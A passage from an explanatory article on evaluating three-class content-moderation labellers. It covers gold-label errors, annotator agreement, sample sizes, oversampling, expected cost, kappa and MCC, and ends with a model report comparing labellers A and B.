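A larger test set reduces sampling error but not the effect of wrong gold labels. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 8 of the 800 safe messages as unsafe, which raises the unsafe class from 50 messages to 58. A perfect labeller would match only 50 of those 58 labels, so its measured recall on the unsafe class would be 0.86, its macro recall 0.95 and its accuracy 0.99. The mislabelled messages are only 1% of the safe class but make up 14% of the messages marked unsafe. With ten times as many messages and the same error rate, the measured unsafe recall would still be 0.86, with a narrower interval around the wrong value.

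The SemEval annotators disagreed far more often than that. Stefan and Nisioi report an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 for the three classes. Kappa is $(P-P_e)/(1-P_e)$, where $P$ is the share of annotator pairs that agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. With the class shares of the public test set, $P_e$ is about 0.52, so two annotators chose the same label for about 83% of answers. If each answer had one correct label and the annotators made independent mistakes, each annotator would be right about 90% of the time, and a perfect labeller would have an accuracy of only about 0.90 against one annotator's labels.

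Disagreement may also mean that an answer has no single correct label. The SemEval organisers allow for this by accepting any annotator's label. But the final evaluation set has two annotators per answer, so when they disagree, as they do on the hardest answers, either of two labels counts as correct.

Stefan and Nisioi's system got 80.0% of clarity labels right when all three annotators agreed on the finer category, and 68.7% when they split two to one. Some of that gap must come from harder answers and some from doubtful gold labels, but the two percentages don't show how much comes from each.

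Agreement on this kind of task can be higher. *PolERo* (2026), which applies the same three classes to Romanian political interviews, reports a kappa of 0.843. An expert also labelled 85 answers independently, and the three annotators matched the expert on 94% to 95% of them. If the expert is right, this comparison measures annotation errors more directly than kappa does.

Annotators with little time for rechecking should start with the rare class, where each wrong label has the largest effect. They should include items on which a labeller agrees with the gold label, not just those on which it disagrees. Correcting only the disagreements can raise the labeller's accuracy but never lower it, because wrong gold labels that match the labeller's mistakes stay in place.

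### How many items to collect

For a margin of error $e$ on a class recall, the simple formula gives

$$g=\frac{1.96^2\,R(1-R)}{e^2}$$

Estimating a class's recall with a margin of error of 0.05 requires 385 items in that class if the recall is 0.5, the worst case, and 139 if it is 0.9. Halving the margin requires four times as many items. If only macro recall needs a margin of 0.05, 129 items in each of the three classes are enough, because errors in the three recalls partly cancel.

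At a prevalence of 5%, the moderation team would have to annotate about 7,700 random messages to find 385 unsafe ones. It can save work by oversampling, which means collecting a larger share of rare messages than occurs in traffic. The added messages must be new. Copying each of the 50 unsafe messages sixteen times would leave A's recall at 0.50 but shrink the calculated interval to 0.47 to 0.53 without adding any information. Collot and colleagues point out that the opposite approach, discarding items from the common classes, wastes expensive gold labels.

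Oversampling changes the class mix, so some metrics need reweighting to describe ordinary traffic. The evaluator multiplies each class's row of the confusion matrix by the class's true prevalence divided by its share of the sample. Accuracy, precision, F1 and its averages, one-versus-rest and pooled AUC, and average precision all need reweighting. Recall, macro recall and Hand and Till's M do not if the team chose messages at random within each class.

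In practice, a team doesn't know a message's class before annotating it, so it might use a screening model to flag likely unsafe messages and annotate more of those. Even recall then needs weights, because the flagged messages are probably easier to label. Suppose the screen flags 80% of unsafe messages, and a labeller finds 60% of the flagged ones but 10% of the rest. The labeller's true recall is 0.50, but its measured recall would be close to 0.60 on a sample made up almost entirely of flagged messages. The team therefore has to annotate some unflagged messages too, and weight each message by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

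Oversampling also improves the estimate of recall much more than the estimate of precision. With 385 messages per class, the standard error of A's recall for unsafe messages would fall from 0.071 to 0.025, but that of its reweighted precision would fall only from 0.060 to 0.052. This is because many false alarms come from safe messages, and the new set has fewer than half as many safe messages. A team that cares about wrongful deletions needs a large sample of safe messages as well.

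## Error costs, kappa and correlation in the choice of a metric

Labeller A has the higher accuracy and labeller B the higher macro recall. To choose between them, the moderation team has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Every metric so far implicitly weights these mistakes. Accuracy, for example, gives the same weight to publishing an unsafe message as to sending a safe one to the human reviewer.

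### Expected cost

Expected cost makes that view explicit. The team sets a cost $w_{ij}$ for giving label $j$ to an item of class $i$, and averages the costs over all items:

$$\text{expected cost}=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,n_{ij}=\sum_i\pi_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

As before, $c_{ij}$ is the share of class $i$'s items that get label $j$. If every mistake costs 1, the expected cost is 0.14 per message for A and 0.18 for B. Now suppose the team chooses these costs:

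| Gold label | Predicted safe | Predicted borderline | Predicted unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Borderline | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 20 | 5 | 0 |

A's 140 mistakes then cost 460 in total and B's 180 cost 330, so the expected cost per message is 0.46 for A and 0.33 for B. The ten unsafe messages that A labels safe account for 200 of its 460.

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends dividing the expected cost by the lowest expected cost achievable by giving every message the same label. Here that label is "borderline", which sends every message to the reviewer and has an expected cost of 1.05 per message. The normalised costs are 0.44 for A and 0.31 for B. A value above 1 would mean that the team would do better without the labeller.

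Ferrer also points out that the prevalences in the formula need not come from the test set, so the team can use the class mix it expects. A's error cost is 0.06 per safe message, 0.90 per borderline one and 5.50 per unsafe one, while B's is 0.20, 0.50 and 1.90. If borderline messages stay three times as common as unsafe ones, A's overall cost falls below B's when more than about 90% of messages are safe.

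An invalid answer can have its own column of costs, because the possible decisions need not match the classes. In the earlier case, A refuses to label 20 of the unsafe messages. A's expected cost is 0.45 if the team's program sends these messages to the reviewer, at a cost of 5 each, and 0.75 if the program publishes them, at a cost of 20 each.

### The costs behind accuracy, macro recall and F1

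Accuracy is 1 minus the expected cost when every mistake costs 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives prostate cancer screening as a case where equal costs make little sense. A missed cancer can kill, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment with lasting side effects.

Macro recall is 1 minus the expected cost when a mistake on class $i$ costs $1/(m\pi_i)$. For the moderation team, a mistake costs 0.42 on a safe message, 2.22 on a borderline one and 6.67 on an unsafe one. The cost depends only on how common the true class is, so calling an unsafe message borderline costs as much as calling it safe, even though a reviewer would see the message only if it was called borderline.

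F1 has no fixed cost matrix. For a single class,

$$1-F_i=\frac{\text{false positives}+\text{false negatives}}{g_i+h_i}$$

where $g_i$ and $h_i$ are again the row and column totals. With the unsafe class as positive, A makes 50 mistakes and B makes 75, but B has the higher F1 (0.516 to 0.500). B labels 105 messages unsafe and A only 50, so the formula divides B's mistakes by 155 and A's by 100. Ferrer calls this an odd thing to reward, since flagging more items is not good in itself. A developer who mainly wants to avoid misses can say so directly by giving them a higher cost.

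*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) also advises against macro F1, because it splits the single decision made for each item into several two-class problems. The paper recommends expected cost for every classification task.

### Choosing the cheapest label for each message

A labeller that returns class probabilities lets the team apply its costs to each message. If $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$, label $j$ has an expected cost of $\sum_i w_{ij}p_i$, and the team picks the label with the lowest. The introduction gave two messages whose most probable class is "safe". With the team's costs, only one of them should get that label:

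| Probabilities (safe, borderline, unsafe) | Cost of "safe" | Cost of "borderline" | Cost of "unsafe" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.51, 0.47, 0.02 | 1.34 | 0.61 | 1.49 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.03 | 1.97 |

Picking the most probable class is the cheapest rule only when all mistakes cost the same.

The team can also use the rule to check its costs. For a message that must be either safe or unsafe, "safe" has the lowest expected cost if the chance of "unsafe" is below 6.25%, and "unsafe" has the lowest if that chance is above 16.7%. In between, the message should go to the reviewer. The rule would therefore delete a message with a 20% chance of being unsafe. If the team would never delete such a message, it has set the cost of wrongful deletion too low.

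Like the F1 cut-off, the rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, or calibrated. If they aren't, Ferrer recommends learning a correction from labelled data outside the test set. Sayin et al. (2025) found that simple, well-calibrated models can be worth more to users than complex models that are hard to calibrate.

Calibration also depends on the class mix. If the prevalences change from $\pi_i$ to $\pi'_i$ and the messages within each class stay similar, the team can multiply each probability by $\pi'_i/\pi_i$ and rescale the results to sum to 1. If 95% of messages are now safe, 3.75% borderline and 1.25% unsafe, the first message in the table has probabilities of 0.83, 0.16 and 0.01, and the label with the lowest expected cost changes from "borderline" to "safe".

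### When nobody knows the costs

The usual objection to expected cost is that evaluators rarely know the costs. Hand and Till say that costs are hard to determine with two classes, that choosing realistic ones for more classes is almost never feasible, and that equal costs are very rarely suitable. Two classes require one cost ratio, three require five, and ten require 89. Hand and Till's pairwise measure M is meant to avoid the need to choose costs.

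AUC may not entirely avoid assumptions about error costs. Flores and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Hand for two classes and calibrated scores. In that setting, AUC amounts to averaging the cost of decisions over many cut-offs, and the model's own scores determine how much weight each cut-off gets. The AUCs of two models can therefore rest on different assumptions about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

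The team often does not need exact costs. If every other mistake costs 1, B has a lower total cost than A when publishing an unsafe message costs more than about 6.7. With the other costs in the team's table, that threshold falls to about 1.4, so the choice is the same at 10, 20 or 40. B also keeps the lower total cost if any one of the six costs is doubled or halved, or if all six change in A's favour at once, each by a factor of up to 1.4.

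With two classes, an evaluator can show results for every combination of error costs and class mix in one plot. *Elaboration on Two Points Raised* describes cost curves, which plot normalised expected cost against a single quantity that combines the two. In its example, on credit applications in Japan, a full decision tree has the lower expected cost when this quantity is below about 0.45, and a tree with a single split does above it. Three classes have too many unknowns for such a plot, but an evaluator can try a plausible range for each cost to the same end.

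If a developer does not know who will use the model, Ferrer and colleagues recommend scoring the probabilities themselves with a proper scoring rule. This is a measure whose expected value is best when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. Two common examples are:

- **Cross-entropy, or log loss:** the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the gold class. One confident mistake can make it very large.
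- **Brier score:** the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the gold class and 0 for the others. It has an upper limit.

Flores and colleagues relate the Brier score and log loss to error costs. With two classes, the Brier score equals the expected cost of the decisions a user would make from the probabilities, averaged evenly over all cost ratios. Log loss gives more weight to extreme ratios. Critics in medicine have objected that no doctor would consider some of those ratios plausible, so Flores and colleagues propose versions that average only over a chosen range.

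Proper scoring rules can't be used to evaluate A and B, which return only hard labels. Expected cost can, but its estimate is noisy when a rare mistake has a high cost. The 95% intervals for expected cost are about 0.33 to 0.59 for A and 0.25 to 0.41 for B.

### Cohen's kappa

Kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient need no costs. Both compare accuracy with the agreement expected by chance. If a program ignored the messages but used each label as often as the labeller does, its expected accuracy would be

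$$e=\sum_i\pi_i\,q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the predicted share of class $i$. Cohen's kappa has the same form as the kappa for annotators in the previous section, with accuracy in place of the annotators' agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-e}{1-e}$$

For A, chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.83 + 0.15 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.6845, so kappa is 0.1755/0.3155 = 0.556. B uses "safe" less often, so its chance agreement is 0.5997 and its kappa is 0.550. A leads B by only 0.006 in kappa, much less than its lead in accuracy. The program that always answers "safe" has a kappa of zero, despite its accuracy of 0.80.

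Chance correction makes kappa depend on the class mix. If 95% of messages were safe and A's error rates within each class stayed the same, its accuracy would rise from 0.86 to 0.93, but its kappa would fall from 0.556 to 0.413. In *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, Delgado and Tibau (2019) describe this as a known paradox, in which even an accurate labeller can have a low kappa when chance agreement is high. Opitz shows that when the classes are equal in size, kappa reduces to rescaled macro recall, which is the same as Foulle's multi-class J (0.475 for A and 0.658 for B).

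### Weighted kappa for ordered classes

Ordinary kappa treats all mistakes alike, but safe, borderline and unsafe form an order. Weighted kappa, which Cohen also proposed, compares the labeller's expected cost with the expected cost of chance agreement:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,n_{ij}/N}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,\pi_i\,q_j}$$

Weighted kappa is the same as ordinary kappa if every mistake has a penalty of 1. The penalty is usually the number of steps between the two classes (linear weights) or the square of that number (quadratic weights).

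| Costs | A | B |
|---|---:|---:|
| All mistakes 1 | 0.556 | 0.550 |
| Linear | 0.597 | 0.571 |
| Quadratic | 0.643 | 0.593 |
| The team's costs | 0.644 | 0.746 |

A leads B under linear and quadratic weights because these penalize calling a safe message unsafe as much as calling an unsafe message safe, and B makes the first mistake 40 times. The team weights the two mistakes differently, and B clearly leads under the team's weights. Anyone who reports a weighted kappa should therefore give the weights.

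### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between gold and predicted labels. In its multi-class form, it has the same numerator as kappa:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-e}{\sqrt{\left(1-\sum_i\pi_i^2\right)\left(1-\sum_i q_i^2\right)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 on average for guessing. It is 0.1755/√(0.335 × 0.2942) = 0.559 for A and 0.566 for B, so MCC ranks B first, while kappa ranks A first.

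Kappa and MCC are equal when each class's predicted share matches its prevalence. Otherwise, MCC is further from zero. A's shares are close to the prevalences, so its MCC is only 0.003 above its kappa. B overuses "borderline" and "unsafe", and its MCC is 0.015 above its kappa. But the standard error of each kappa is about 0.03, so neither ranking is good evidence about which labeller is better. The ranking also reverses in Opitz's figures for the 2017 tweet contest, where NNEMBs is ahead of DataStories on kappa (0.470 to 0.465) but behind on MCC (0.470 to 0.480).

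The main case for MCC comes from work on two classes. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that MCC is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the two-class matrix. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, add that MCC reflects precision as well as recall. One of their examples is a classifier with a recall of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95 when positives are very rare. If 1% of items are positive, its balanced accuracy is 0.97, but five in six of its positive predictions are wrong. Its MCC is 0.40, which partly reflects these errors.

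With three classes, however, a labeller can have a high MCC even if it misses every message in one class. Suppose it labels every safe and borderline message correctly but calls all 50 unsafe messages borderline. Its recall for the unsafe class is zero, yet its MCC is 0.86.

Opitz and Ferrer both object that MCC favours classifiers with uneven predictions, whatever the true class mix. Ferrer gives an example with 500 items in each of two classes. A classifier that makes 125 mistakes on each class has an MCC of 0.50. One that makes all 250 mistakes on the same class has an MCC of 0.58, although accuracy and balanced accuracy are 0.75 for both. Opitz also finds kappa easier to interpret, because its denominator is the best possible improvement over chance.

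### When a mistake raises kappa or MCC

Opitz proves that one more mistake can raise either measure. Suppose a labeller ignores the text of 100 messages:

| Gold label | Predicted safe | Predicted borderline | Predicted unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 81 | 9 | 0 |
| Borderline | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Accuracy and chance agreement are both 0.82, so kappa and MCC are zero. Adding an unsafe message that the labeller calls borderline lowers accuracy to 0.812, but it lowers chance agreement further, to 0.805, and kappa and MCC both rise to 0.036. One could defend the rise because the labeller did not call the unsafe message safe, but it would surprise a reader who expects mistakes to lower the score.

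For kappa, this can happen only when kappa is less than half the accuracy, which is not true of A or B. Delgado and Tibau also warn that a worse classifier can have a higher kappa, and they prefer MCC. Their warning matters most for very poor labellers, because on a fixed set of messages, changing a correct label to a wrong one can raise kappa only if kappa is already negative.

### One recommended metric, or an argument for each choice

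Several authors recommend a single metric. Collot and colleagues choose balanced accuracy for ranking judges, and consider chance correction irrelevant when the true labels are known. Chicco and Jurman (2025), in *Comment on "Using genomic data and machine learning to predict antibiotic resistance"*, criticise a tutorial for recommending accuracy and F1, and recommend MCC instead for two-class problems. Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, argues that expected cost is more general, easier to interpret and more adaptable than F-scores or MCC.

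Opitz thinks that no metric is perfect, because any single number discards part of the confusion matrix. Authors should argue for their choice, starting by comparing the class mix in the test set with the one they expect in use. If they can't make a strong case for one metric, they can report several and name more than one winner. Hand and Till agree that no single measure is perfect. Chicco and colleagues accept that MCC is less informative than the full matrix, and advise ignoring it when the prevalence in the test set is arbitrary.

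Ferrer's and Opitz's positions are closer than they seem, because expected cost is a family of metrics, and choosing a cost matrix requires the kind of argument that Opitz asks for. When a known user will act on the labels, as the moderation team will, expected cost is the best basis for a decision. A public benchmark has many users with different error costs, so publishing the confusion matrix is more useful there than choosing one score. The case for MCC as a default is weaker with three classes, because MCC can be high even when the labeller misses a whole class.

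Few authors argue for their choice of metric. Opitz examined 42 overview papers for SemEval classification tasks from a five-year period. Only 23.8% gave a formula for the metric. To justify using it, 73.8% gave no argument or a stock phrase such as "As is standard", and 14.3% gave a weak argument, such as that the labels were imbalanced. The remaining five papers, or 11.9% (Opitz's paper prints 10.9%), gave a sensible argument.

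Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to check how 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024 evaluated two-class models. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences, and proper scoring rules were rare at all three.

### A model report for labellers A and B

The following report assumes that the 1,000 messages are a random sample of the team's traffic and that the team set its costs before seeing the results.

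| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Labellers | A and B, with the model version, prompt, settings and answer-reading program for each |
| Test set | 1,000 messages, sampled at random: 800 safe, 150 borderline, 50 unsafe |
| Gold labels | One per message, with the number of annotators and their agreement |
| Expected class mix in use | 80% safe, 15% borderline, 5% unsafe, as in the test set |
| Invalid answers | None. The rule set in advance was to count them as misses and send the messages to the reviewer |
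| Main metric | Expected cost, because the team acts on every label and some mistakes do far more harm than others |
| Costs | Unsafe called safe 20, unsafe called borderline 5, borderline called safe 2, safe called unsafe 2, other mistakes 1 |
| AUC | Not reported, because both labellers return only hard labels |

**Confusion matrices (rows are gold labels)**

| Gold label | A: safe | A: borderline | A: unsafe | A: invalid | B: safe | B: borderline | B: unsafe | B: invalid |
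|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 760 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 680 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Borderline | 60 | 75 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 10 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 40 | 0 |

**Results with 95% intervals**

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Expected cost per message | $\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}n_{ij}/N$ | 0.46 (0.33–0.59) | 0.33 (0.25–0.41) |
| Recall, safe | $n_{ii}/g_i$ | 0.95 (0.93–0.96) | 0.85 (0.82–0.87) |
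| Recall, borderline | $n_{ii}/g_i$ | 0.50 (0.42–0.58) | 0.67 (0.59–0.74) |
| Recall, unsafe | $n_{ii}/g_i$ | 0.50 (0.37–0.63) | 0.80 (0.67–0.89) |
| Precision, unsafe | $n_{ii}/h_i$ | 0.50 (0.37–0.63) | 0.38 (0.29–0.48) |
| Accuracy | $\sum_i n_{ii}/N$ | 0.86 (0.84–0.88) | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) |
| Macro recall | $\frac13\sum_i R_i$ | 0.65 (0.60–0.70) | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) |
| Macro F1, mean of class F1s | $\frac13\sum_i 2n_{ii}/(g_i+h_i)$ | 0.66 (0.61–0.71) | 0.67 (0.63–0.71) |

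The intervals for class recall, precision and accuracy are Wilson intervals, and the others are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Sending every message to the reviewer would cost 1.05 per message.

B's average error cost is 0.13 lower per message than A's. The interval for this difference is −0.02 to 0.28 if we ignore that both labelled the same messages, so the reduction is likely but not certain. B's advantage in recall for unsafe messages is clearer, at 0.30, with a paired interval of 0.15 to 0.45. However, a larger share of B's deletions will be mistaken. With these error costs, the team should use B, but it should check the class mix regularly, because A has the lower average cost if more than about 90% of messages are safe.
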